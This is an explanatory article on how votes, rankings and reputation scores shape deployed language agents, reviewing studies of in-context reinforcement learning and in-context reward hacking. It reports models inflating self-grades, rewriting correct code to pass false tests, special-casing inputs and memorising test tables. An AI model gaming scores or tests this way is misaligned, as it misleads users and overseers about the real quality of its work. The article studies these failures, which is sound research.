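# How votes, rankings and reputation scores shape the behaviour of language agents during deployment

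## How votes, ranks and reputation reach a deployed agent

A language agent is a program that runs a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in a loop. The model reads a description of its surroundings, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Such agents now write forum posts, shop and run errands in places where people or other agents can give them likes, upvotes, ranks and reputation scores. One such place is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. There is dispute over whether these signals change what an agent does during a single deployment, without retraining, and whether any change serves or damages what the signal was supposed to measure.

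### The loop, the context and the memory

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives a standard description of the loop. The program converts whatever it observes into text and passes the text to the model. The model replies with text, and the program reads an action from the reply and carries it out, such as a search, a purchase or a comment under somebody's post. The outcome comes back as text and the cycle repeats. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

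Inside the loop, the model's weights usually stay the same. These are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns one text into another. Most developers leave them alone after training because retraining is expensive. The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next, which Sumers and colleagues call being stateless. Any information it has about this particular deployment must therefore be in the text it receives on the current call, known as the context. If yesterday's upvotes are not in the context, the model has no information about them.

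The program around the model determines what goes into the context. Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, or on one of its relatives. According to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), these programs start the context with files of instructions on the agent's persona, its owner and its tools, then add the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. When the conversation outgrows the space, the program replaces the older turns with a summary. Anything meant to last beyond the current session has to go into a notes file on disk, which the program loads at the start of a later session. A larger context can't replace this file, because it expands working memory without giving the agent storage that survives from one session to the next (*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, 2026).

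OpenClaw agents also work when nobody is talking to them. At regular intervals, the program has the agent go through a checklist, the heartbeat file, which may include a visit to a social network. The posts there show their votes, and moderators have pinned or featured some of the posts. In the January 2026 version that Zhang and colleagues examined, this happens by default in the same session as the owner's conversation, so the posts and their votes enter the context that the agent later uses to answer its owner.

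An agent's behaviour depends on both its weights and its context, and a change in either can alter it. When the model sees a situation along with certain notes, it takes a given action with probability p(action | situation, notes). The weights fix p but not the notes, so an agent can learn during deployment without any change to its weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that receives a task, reads a stored skill (a folder of instructions and code), acts, gets feedback, and rewrites the skill if the attempt failed. With the weights frozen throughout, its accuracy rose above that of a static version by 13.7 percentage points on the General AI Assistants benchmark and by 20.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions. The feedback came from a judge that had the correct answer, so it was much more informative than a stranger's upvote.

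### Who gives the scores

A vote is one reader's verdict on one piece of output, such as an upvote, a like or a thumbs-down. Most sites have human voters, but Moltbook's voters are agents. A rank is a position in a list, which a platform's formula assigns, typically from votes and the age of the post. Moltbook sorts its feeds by "hot", "new" or "top", and its home page also has a leaderboard, which *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes as karma-based. Karma is Moltbook's reputation score, a running total that belongs to the agent rather than to any one post. It rises by one for every upvote and falls by one for every downvote, according to Wieczorek (2026) in *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*. Online markets used reputation scores long before language agents existed, so that buyers could learn about a stranger's past dealings before sending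 money.

A vote is one voter's judgement, however careless. A rank or karma total is calculated from votes, so no single voter has decided that the agent deserves it. Its usefulness depends on who is voting. Human sites use votes as a crowdsourced filter for quality, but *Form Without Function* (2026) points out that nobody can assume that votes do this when every voter is an AI agent.

Rankings and reviews may also influence agents outside social networks. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) expect that an agent shopping for its user may respond to a platform's rankings and other agents' reviews as well as to the product. They also define a society of agents partly by the platform's rules, including those on what information is visible. Visibility rules matter here because a platform can collect votes on an agent's work without ever showing them to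 the agent.

### Four routes from a score to a change

The most direct route runs through the agent's own record. It reads the scores of its earlier posts and writes the next one differently.

An agent can also read the counts on posts by other people or agents. Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, built a simulated copy of the Chinese network Weibo with 558 agents, all running the same small model. Each time an agent became active, its prompt contained a batch of posts with their running totals of likes and reshares, a profile, and the agent's eight most recent interactions. The agent then chose to read, like, repost or quote. Because the model was the same throughout, the totals could affect that choice only through the prompt. In the simulated network in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*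 (2025), agents also see like and reply counts, but the program sorts the feed partly by total engagement. An agent there could infer what is popular from the order of the posts even if the counts were removed.

When an agent reads its own scores or other people's counts, the effect is in-context, because the signal becomes part of the text that shapes the agent's output. The remaining routes do not require the agent to see the signal.

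Consider what a ranked front page does. Suppose an agent ends one post in ten with a question, quite at random, and readers always give those posts the most upvotes. The platform takes each batch of ten posts and displays only the top one. The chance that a batch contains at least one post ending in a question is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. So roughly two displayed posts in three will end in a question, against one in ten of the posts the agent wrote. A visitor who reads only the front page would conclude that the agent had learned to ask questions, and would be wrong. Engineers use the same procedure on purpose, under the name best-of-n: draw n outputs from a model and keep the one with the highest score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats selection as one of three places where a score can act, beside the weights and persistent text such as instructions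 or memory, and notes that a single best-of-n call can exploit a scorer's mistakes with no learning at all. A researcher can guard against the illusion by counting everything the agent posted, including the posts nobody saw. (If the visitors to the front page are themselves agents, their contexts fill up with the winners, and that may well change what they write. But then the change has come through their reading.)

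Scores can also feed later training. When a user of Claude presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it to train its models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of training on approval. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and the developer then adjusts the language model's weights until its outputs score well with the reward model. The effect appears in a later version of the language model, possibly in deployments where nobody votes. One known result is sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. An agent that seeks approval on a forum may therefore have learned to do so in training. If it seeks approval exactly as much with the scores hidden, the scores in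 its context were not the cause.

### One agent, three posts

Wren is an invented agent that runs on OpenClaw and posts on a forum for agents. On Monday it publishes a careful note about a bug in a calendar tool and gets 2 upvotes. On Tuesday it tells the story of how it nearly deleted its owner's calendar and gets 40. On Wednesday it compares two backup tools and gets 3. On Thursday the heartbeat prompts it to write again.

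Suppose the program fetches Wren's profile page, including scores, before the model writes. The context now holds three posts and their scores, and stories of near-disaster seem to do better than technical notes. The inference is weak. Tuesday's post was also the only one in the first person, it may have gone up at a busier hour, and an early vote or two may have lifted it up the ranked list, where more readers saw it. Three scores are too few to separate these explanations. The model can still act on the pattern, and Thursday's post may be another story of near-disaster.

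If the program fetches the same posts without their scores, Wren can learn nothing from the votes. The context still shows that it has been writing about calendars and backups, so the model can continue with those subjects or try a new one, but it cannot favour Tuesday's post because readers did. Swapping the numbers in the forum's database, so that Monday's note had 40 upvotes and Tuesday's story had 2, would change neither the context nor the weights, so every possible fourth post would be exactly as probable as before.

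That holds only if the scores are kept out completely, and they can reach the agent indirectly. A post with 40 upvotes may draw more replies, which the agent reads. Wren's owner may notice the 40 and add a line to the instruction file asking for more stories. Or Wren may have looked up the score on Tuesday evening and written it in that day's log. According to Wieczorek, an OpenClaw agent starts each session by reading the log for that day and the day before. Tuesday's entry would be in the context on Wednesday but missing on Thursday, unless the agent had copied it into its long-term notes. A line in those notes that readers like confessions would come back every session, long after the score itself had left the context. Wahi makes a similar point about persistent text in general. A misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of answers, whereas a misleading explanation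 inside one round of revision may spoil one. However, a person can open the file, read the line and delete it.

### Proxies and reward hacking

Whether another narrow escape would be a bad thing depends on what the forum is for. If it exists so that agents can trade useful knowledge, upvotes serve as a proxy for usefulness, which nobody can count directly. Wang and colleagues count a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the ordering of the real objective, and they are right to emphasise ordering. An automatic welcome that gave every post ten extra upvotes would inflate all the scores harmlessly, because the better post would still have more. But if Monday's bug report was the most useful of Wren's three posts and Tuesday's story the least, the upvotes put them in the wrong order, and chasing upvotes leads away from usefulness. A score also loses information. A true story and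 an invented one can both collect 40 upvotes, and anything that responds only to the score will treat them the same.

Reward hacking is the pursuit of a proxy at the expense of the goal behind it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with the first formal definition, from 2022, under which a proxy is unhackable only when raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Almost any vote count fails this strict standard, since a single way of winning more votes with worse posts is enough. That failure doesn't determine what any given agent will do.

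Wahi offers a test that applies to an actual record of behaviour. Let Ĵ be the average proxy score and J the average quality according to some independent assessment. The sign of trouble is a step from time t to time t + 1 at which

Ĵ(t + 1) > Ĵ(t) while J(t + 1) < J(t).

Reward hacking can raise an agent's score while making its work worse, but Wahi does not consider this a complete definition, because an exploit can also leave quality unchanged. In one production system, a change to a prompt raised the share of outputs that passed an AI judge's check on their stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and precision at the real task, identifying defects, did not change. Much of the research on reward hacking concerns training, where rewards alter the weights, but *COBALT* (2026), a paper on code generation, is among those that study in-context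 reward hacking, which requires no change to the weights.

A vote, rank or reputation score can distort an agent's behaviour during deployment only if the agent sees the signal and responds to it. The agent sees the signal if the number, the list position or some lesson drawn from them is in its context, which researchers can usually check in a log of what the program fetched. It responds if it would have acted differently had the signal been different. A log is not enough to establish this, and the best evidence is an experiment that shows the same agent the same posts with altered scores. Records from a live platform are a poor substitute because popular posts differ from unpopular ones in many ways besides their popularity.

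Finally, the response must depart from the real goal. This is the hardest condition to establish because it requires a measure of quality that does not come from the votes. Wahi concedes that "true reward" is an idealization, which in practice means independent tests or expert review, and these have faults of their own. Without such a measure, a change in behaviour proves very little. For example, Wren's stories might include a warning that keeps a dozen other agents from deleting their owners' calendars. Wren would then have seen the votes and responded to them with the behaviour they were meant to encourage.

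## How a model improves against a score in its context

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Normally a training algorithm causes this change by adjusting the program's weights. Wren's weights stay fixed, so it can learn from its upvotes only by reading them. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, and they disagree about how much of the improvement is due to the reward.

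### A growing list of attempts and rewards

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested a deliberately minimal version in *Reward Is Enough*. The model receives a task description and makes an attempt, a scorer gives the attempt a number, and the program stores both in a buffer. The program then builds a new prompt from the task description, all the attempts so far with their numbers, and a short instruction. The word "Reward" precedes each number, and the model gets no other feedback, such as a correct answer or a comment on its mistakes. The next attempt goes into the buffer too, so the prompt grows each round until it fills the available space.

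The instruction alternates between exploration and exploitation. The model is told in one round to give a response completely different from all the earlier ones, and in the next to use the earlier attempts to earn a higher reward. An agent needs both because an untried option is often worse than the current favourite, but the agent has to try it to find out when it is better. In another version of the procedure, the model decides in each round whether to explore or exploit.

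Ordinary reinforcement learning draws each action from a policy π_θ(action | state) and changes the weights θ as the rewards come in. Song and colleagues draw it from

π_θ(action | state, context)

and leave θ alone. The state is the task plus whatever the model has written of its current response, and the context is the list of earlier attempts and rewards. This is the same formula as p(action | situation, notes) for a deployed agent, with one particular kind of notes.

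Some theory suggests that this can work. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* that a simplified, single-layer version of the networks behind language models can imitate a reinforcement learning algorithm on a simple class of problems. But the proof assumes a special pretraining objective, so it doesn't show what commercial models do.

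### Results on four kinds of task

In the Game of 24, the player must combine four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a hundred of these puzzles, with 50 rounds on each. GPT-4.1 also generated the rewards, using a different prompt to score each step by whether 24 still looked reachable. A separate program checked the answers, but the model never saw the results. The model solved 90% of the puzzles at least once with alternating instructions and 84% with a free choice of instruction, compared with 6% in a single attempt.

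Song and colleagues compared their method, which uses numerical feedback, mainly with two methods that use verbal feedback. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer and revises it. In Reflexion, the model writes a reflection on each scored attempt and reads its reflections before trying again. The table also includes best-of-n, which selects the best of several independent attempts.

| Test | Model | In-context reinforcement learning | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Best-of-n |
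|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, puzzles solved | GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 44% | 49% |
| ScienceWorld, best score out of 100 | GPT-4.1 mini | 88 | 83 | 74 | 75 |
| AIME, problems solved | Qwen3-32B | 47% | 43% | 33% | – |
| HMMT, problems solved | Qwen3-32B | 33% | 17% | 23% | – |

ScienceWorld is a text-based simulation where an agent does school science experiments, such as melting or boiling a substance, and earns points for completing sub-goals. AIME and HMMT are American mathematics competitions for high school students. The model also had to write four coherent paragraphs, each ending with one of four unrelated sentences. An AI judge preferred the results of this writing task to those from Reflexion in 59% of comparisons and to those from best-of-n in 94%.

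The advantage shrank when Qwen3-32B ran in its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering. In-context reinforcement learning solved 80% of the AIME problems, compared with 83% for Self-Refine, and tied with Reflexion at 60% on HMMT. Most leading models now reason this way, so the method may add less today than the large gains on the Game of 24 suggest.

Repeated sampling explains part of the gain. The 90% figure counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right, and fifty different attempts would solve more puzzles than one even if the model learned nothing. Song and colleagues measured this effect with best-of-n, using the true answers to choose among the attempts. The success rate rose from 6% to 49%, about half of the total improvement. The other half depends on the context, but the context contains the attempts as well as their rewards.

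### How much the reward contributes

To separate the two, Song and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. Performance fell when they set all rewards to zero or kept only the three latest attempts in the context. It was also much worse when they showed the model no rewards and only asked for something different each time.

Each of these comparisons changes two things at once. Setting every reward to zero removes the true scores but also marks good attempts as failures, so the drop in performance could come from the false scores rather than the missing true ones. The run that asked only for something different dropped both the rewards and the exploitation instruction, and either change could have hurt performance.

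A better test keeps the attempts and the instruction fixed and changes only the scores. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on two programming benchmarks and ScienceWorld, using Qwen-3.5-9B, a fairly small model. The runs used true rewards, random rewards, no rewards, or flipped rewards that labelled the best attempts as the worst. In every case, the model did better than it did without any context. Compared with true rewards, flipped rewards slightly lowered scores on the programming tasks. Random or missing rewards made no statistically detectable difference to the final scores, although the margins of error allow for a small one. In ScienceWorld, the prompt even told the model to imitate its high-scoring episodes and avoid repeating the low-scoring ones.

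Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model mostly imitates the earlier attempts in its context. When it saw only a programming problem, 16% of its solutions matched one of ten stored attempts. When it also saw the attempts, without their rewards, 34% did. Adding the true rewards shifted the copying towards good attempts, as reinforcement learning would, but the shift was small. Flipping the best attempt's reward changed the rate at which the model reproduced it by 1.4 percentage points, whereas moving the same attempt to the end of the list raised the rate from 3% to more than 13%. Explicitly telling the model not to imitate the earlier failures had little effect.

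Kwon and colleagues then repeated the comparison with six models, using the same five stored attempts in every condition. The stored attempts helped in 147 of 360 model-problem pairings, but true rewards beat both random and flipped ones in only 14 of those. That count slightly understates the benefit of true rewards. When attempts accumulated from round to round, as they do in Song's procedure, up to half of the improved tasks on one benchmark did better with true rewards. If the rewards made no difference, the true ones would still come out on top about a third of the time. None of the models was among the largest, and the researchers do not rule out that bigger ones make more use of rewards.

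In other experiments, rewards had a much larger effect. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, gave models texts to classify and a reward that depended on whether the chosen label was right. Removing or inverting the rewards stopped the learning. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini only the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended, and asked it to reconstruct their abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the attempt. The best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44, while the model with rewards in its context reached 0.59 after 200 rounds. This measure doesn't penalise surplus words, so longer abstracts may account for some of the rise. Still, the model could hardly have reached that score by imitating its own first guesses.

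The most likely explanation for the conflict is that a reward matters when it contains information the model lacks. A competent model can often tell which of ten programs looks right, so a score beside each adds little. A score is more useful when the model cannot tell what is right, such as which words a stranger used in an abstract it has never read. Forum votes probably fall in between. A model has read many popular posts in training and can guess what people like, but it knows much less about the readers of one forum. Wren would learn almost nothing new from the votes if its audience had ordinary tastes. The votes would be most useful, and could change its behaviour most, if the audience liked something unexpected.

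### Trouble with exploration

Even a model that uses its rewards can settle too early on a mediocre option. The standard test for this is the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options with unknown payouts. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave models five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of its longest runs, GPT-4 with a basic prompt pressed the best button only a few times and then never pressed it again. The only combination of model and prompt that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, room to reason, and a summary of each button's average payout, which the program calculated for it.

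Those models are old, but newer ones have a milder form of the same problem. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests models on search tasks with traps, such as a tree in which the rewards on the most attractive branches start high and then level off. With 36 queries, GPT-5 found 58% of the maximum reward in the tree, while a simple strategy written in a few lines of code found 94%. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs improved the results, and so did periodically replacing the history with a summary. Both remedies reduce the influence of early attempts on later ones.

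Reasoning helps models more with interpreting evidence than with gathering it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and models looked for the one button in four that showed red 90% of the time, while the others showed red 50% of the time. Extended reasoning cut the losses from drawing the wrong conclusion by 10.9 percentage points, but cut the losses from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. Some models matched people at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press. A model's stated plan is also not a reliable guide to what it will choose. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, but how strongly they stated the intention to explore did not correlate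 with how novel their choices were.

Votes can still have a large influence on an agent that explores badly. Such an agent might see the 40 upvotes for Wren's near-disaster story and write near-disaster stories from then on, though that one result could have been luck, whereas a good explorer would treat it as a lead and keep testing other kinds of post. Song's procedure guards against this by requiring something new in every other round, but Wren has no such instruction.

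Downvotes may affect an agent differently from a lack of upvotes. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that models explored substantially more when rewards were negative numbers than when they were positive numbers with the same differences between them. The experiment had few repetitions, but if the result holds, a post score of −3 might lead an agent to experiment when a score of 2 would not.

### Agents that like each other's posts

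Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Learning to Make Friends*, used a setup closer to a real platform, in which 30 GPT-4o mini agents discussed climate change for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent took three actions, each of which could be a post, a comment, a private message or nothing, and then liked, disliked or ignored what the others had published. Before the next round, it received its latest reward scores and a description of its best round so far. In one of the two conditions compared, the agent also received tips from a "coach", a separate prompt used to compare the agent's scores with its targets and suggest whom to approach and about what.

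The reward had five parts, and likes entered the one for self-presentation. For an agent that published n posts in a round and received L⁺ likes and L⁻ dislikes on them, this part was

R = (1 − β) · n/3 + β · F, where F = ½ [1 + tanh((L⁺ − L⁻) / 29n)].

The first term rewards posting and the second rewards approval. The 29 is the number of possible voters, and 29n is replaced by 29 when n = 0. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. If β is ½, one post that nobody votes on earns 0.42, one post that all 29 others like earns 0.61, and three posts that nobody votes on earn 0.75. An agent could therefore raise its score more by posting often than by writing one post that everyone liked.

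Scores generally rose over the rounds, with or without the coach. Coaching sped up some of the early gains but made little difference by the end, except for coordination and emotional support, and Schneider and colleagues call its overall effect modest. The rise is weak evidence that the agents learned from likes. Their instructions described growing the chosen rewards as their "only goal", explained how each reward worked, and recommended tactics that an agent could follow without looking at its likes, such as ending posts with a clear question. The published comparison covers only agents with and without a coach, so it cannot show what would have happened with false scores or none.

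### From laboratory rewards to platform votes

In Song's experiments, every attempt is at the same task and gets its reward before the next one begins. Votes on a forum arrive over hours or days. If Wren checks its profile soon after posting, a post that will end up with 40 upvotes may still have 2, and the low number goes into the context. Wren's posts also cover different topics. Kwon and colleagues found that attempts at one programming problem made the results on another worse. Forum posts have more in common than programming problems do, but a score for a note on calendars still gives Wren only limited information about how to write one on backups.

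Many posts get hardly any votes, and the votes they do get are noisy. Suppose one kind of post succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, the same gap as between the buttons in Krishnamurthy's bandit experiments. After m posts of each kind, the difference between the two observed success rates has a standard deviation of √(0.48/m). The true gap of 0.2 is twice that when m is 48. An agent that posts once a day would therefore need over three months to compare two styles with reasonable confidence, and the audience might change in the meantime.

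Models do not handle noise well even when they have time. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a limited number of noisy laboratory measurements with which to find the best candidate. Three used most of their measurements to re-test candidates they had already tried. In one setting, another model trusted single readings, which is the error Wren would make by building on one popular story. All five models ended with a worse choice than a basic scripted strategy in that setting. Some noise is tolerable, since Monea and colleagues' most robust method still learned when 10% of the rewards were inverted. But a vote count that depends on the hour of posting and the first few readers may well be less reliable than that.

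Finally, the experiments label the number as a reward and usually tell the model to increase it, whereas a forum page only shows a number next to an arrow. If models respond weakly to a number they are told to maximise, they will probably respond even more weakly to one that comes without instructions, unless training has already disposed them to seek approval. When they do respond, the result depends on what the score measures, and improvement against a poorly chosen score can become in-context reward hacking.

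Votes may have more effect once they are converted from numbers into words or used to select examples. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical rewards in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", flipping the words did noticeably more harm than flipping the numbers, which suggests that the words influenced the model more. On the programming tasks, a context of the highest-scoring attempts also gave better results than one of the lowest-scoring. A program that loaded only Wren's most popular posts would therefore let the votes steer Wren's writing through imitation, even with the scores deleted. A line in Wren's notes saying that readers like confessions could also steer the writing, but Kwon's main experiments used raw attempts and raw scores and did not test such notes.

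## When the score rises and quality does not

An agent that learns from its scores gets better at whatever the scores measure. If the improvement does not serve the real goal, or if it harms someone else, it is called in-context reward hacking. Researchers use this term in two senses, which require different evidence.

### A bad proxy or a harmful side effect

In the narrower sense, reward hacking occurs when a proxy diverges from the goal it stands for. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to cases where an evaluator gives a model rising scores while the quality of its work, as people judge it, stays level or falls. Detecting this requires a measure of quality that does not come from the evaluator.

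In the wider sense, Wang and colleagues include agents that process their own earlier outputs and cause harmful side effects while pursuing a proxy. The proxy itself may be perfectly accurate. Suppose Wren's owner asks for popular posts, and the stories of near-disaster really are popular, but each one includes details from the owner's calendar. The votes measure what the owner asked for, but more calendar details leak as the votes rise. In the best-known example, which Pan and colleagues report second-hand, Alexander Pan and others used simulated people to show that repeatedly revising tweets for engagement also made them more toxic.

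The two senses are the same if the goal includes everything the owner cares about, because popularity is then a poor proxy for the full goal of "popular posts that reveal nothing private". They remain separate in experiments, where a researcher has to decide in advance what to measure. Most available experiments test the narrower sense.

### Essays with one model as author and judge

Pan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now dated, but few later experiments measure quality as well. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of the model, the judge, gave each essay written advice and marks from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality. Another copy, the author, used the advice and marks to rewrite the essay. Both had the same rubric. Five rounds of edits produced six versions of each essay,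 including the original.

The researchers also hired 23 people who had humanities degrees or taught humanities, and had three of them mark each version against that rubric. No rater saw two versions of the same essay, so nobody could reward a draft merely for improving on the last one. An "offline" judge, the same model as the judge in the loop, marked the essays under the same conditions as the human raters. It saw one essay at a time, without the conversation, and its marks never reached the author.

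With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose and levelled off at a high value, while the human marks fell at the end. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human marks either stopped improving after the first edit or fell in the last few rounds.

The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human raters', even though it was the same model as the author and the judge in the conversation. Pan and colleagues suggest that an author and a judge built on the same model share its blind spots, so the edits drift towards essays that both misjudge. The offline result means that shared blind spots cannot fully explain the inflated scores. The conversation must also have contributed, perhaps because it showed the judge that the author had followed its advice.

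Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see. The author and the judge each saw either one or three, which made four combinations and 92 series of essays per model. When both copies saw the same number of rounds, and therefore the same conversation, the judge's marks differed clearly from the human ones. When one copy saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Context length alone can't explain this, because pairs that saw one round each had less context in total than the mismatched pairs but still showed the gap. When both copies saw the same context, the gap was wider with three rounds than with one.

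Pan and colleagues propose that a growing shared conversation leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. The instructions that distinguish the author from the judge also make up a shrinking share of the text. A judge with a different view of the history is less likely to repeat the author's mistake. The experiment did not test this mechanism directly, and with only 23 essays in each combination, it could have missed a modest gap in the mismatched pairs.

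GPT-4 showed less reward hacking. Its judge's scores were also too high, especially in the middle rounds, but human marks rose in the later rounds, so the two did not move in opposite directions. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. A plausible reason is that GPT-4's standards were closer to the raters', so edits that raised the judge's score were more often real improvements, but a comparison of two models cannot confirm this.

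Voters on a forum have not read Wren's notes or drafts, even if they run on the same model. If shared context is the main cause of this kind of inflation, their votes should be less vulnerable to it than the marks Wren gives itself. The risk is greater if Wren drafts a post, predicts its votes and redrafts it, all in one conversation.

### Newer models in the same kind of loop

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Rohan Alexander (2026) put seven recent models through a similar loop. One model found a dataset, analysed it and wrote a short paper. A grader model marked the project on 26 criteria and commented on each, and the writer then revised it in a new session. Every model graded its own work and that of every other model. After two revisions, the average mark had risen from 59% to 76%.

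On average, models marked their own final projects about 9 percentage points higher than the other six models did. The weaker models caused this gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 overrated itself by 37 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 23, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 marked itself 7 points lower than the others did and GPT-6 Sol 3 points lower. General leniency explains part of the gap, since the models that overrated themselves tended to mark everyone generously. But Haiku was also especially poor at spotting its own faults. Opus gave Haiku's first projects an average of 2%, often because they presented generated data as real, while Haiku gave them 54%.

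Alexander also had the writers revise their work with the same time and tools but no feedback. The six models that had not written the final projects gave them 73% with feedback and 65% without it, so graders outside the feedback loop could see the improvement. The feedback mostly helped weaker writers. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, reached 87% with it and 78% without it. It made almost no difference for the strongest writers, and Opus reached 94% with it and 93% without it.

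That is some evidence against widespread reward hacking, but those graders were language models too, and graders that miss the same faults will agree with one another even when they are wrong. When Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a high-scoring project, only the use of simulated data lowered the marks substantially.

In *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol drafted patents, and a separately run judge marked them from 1 to 10 and recommended changes. In the fastest setting, the average mark rose from 5.43 to 6.71 over four rounds, compared with 6.33 when the model revised without the judge's report. A patent attorney then marked 22 drafts independently. The judge's and attorney's marks correlated strongly for the quality of the figures (0.83), but hardly at all for how well the drafts would withstand examination by the patent office (0.04).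 The correlation was also weak for the strength of the legal claims (0.10), but nearly all drafts received similar marks on that measure, so the correlation is not very informative. Overall, the judge's marks were 1.85 points higher than the attorney's. The extra 0.38 points that the model gained from the judge's reports may therefore reflect real improvement, better figures, or changes an attorney would not value.

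Hacking that comes from training can be harder to expose. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about their answers to school mathematics problems, with step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers, and a strict panel of three families accepted 55% of them. In Pan's experiment, by contrast, the same model stopped inflating its marks once it could no longer see the conversation. An evaluator with a fresh context may therefore catch in-context hacking but miss hacking by a model trained on its verdicts.

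### Correct programs and wrong tests

Computer programs are easier to assess than essays because hidden tests can check them. In an experiment in *COBALT*, models attempted 184 programming problems, each with a few visible tests. The researchers swapped the expected outputs of two of these tests, so a correct program would fail both. After writing a program, the model saw one visible test that the program failed and could revise the program, up to eight times. It did not see the other tests or how many the program passed. The hidden tests were all correct.

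If a model starts with a correct program, that program passes every sound test, so the only feedback the model can receive is false. If the model changes the program in response, the new version may fail a sound test in the next round, giving the model reason to change it back.

| Model | Correct at first | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
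| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 25.0% |

Every model ended with fewer correct programs than it began with. GPT-5 tended to revise its program to pass whichever test it had just seen and often undid the change a round later, so its success rate went up and down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often accumulated mistakes, but it improved steadily when all the tests were sound, so revision itself was not the problem.

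In one case, a model had written a program to recognise prime numbers and had already adjusted it to treat 2 as not prime. When a false test then required 0 to be prime, the model added a line to treat it as prime. Such blatant exceptions were relatively rare for most models. More often, the model concluded that it had misunderstood the problem and began to solve a different one. This drift accounted for 40% to 70% of the errors in most models, and it is harder to spot because the resulting program looks like an honest attempt.

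"Hacking" may be a harsh word for trusting a false test, since a programmer with an insistent client might do the same. But the same pattern matters for votes. Suppose Wren posts a correct bug report and readers vote it down because they believe the bug is somewhere else. Rewriting the report to agree with them will improve the score but make the report wrong.

*COBALT* also reports that reinforcement learning on programming tasks made the problem worse. Identified cases in Qwen3 8B rose from 229 to 855, but this exaggerates the change because the count includes only programs that pass all the sound visible tests, and a better programmer writes more of those. The share of correct programs lost over eight revisions differed much less, at 10% for the original model and 12% for the trained one. Including false tests in training had a clearer effect. The number of cases fell to 85, and the model's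 success rate rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over the eight revisions despite the false tests, though its score on a different benchmark was slightly lower.

Correct tests can also mislead an agent if they cover too little. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write 30 substantial programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests checked those features in combination. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, in line with the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

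Zhao and colleagues overstate the case by treating the whole gap as reward hacking. A half-finished program whose features work one at a time would show the same gap even if its author had never seen a test. Better evidence of reward hacking is that the gap never closed as the agents kept working, and in several settings it grew. More rounds of revision should have closed it if the programs were merely unfinished.

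### When the best score is a bad choice

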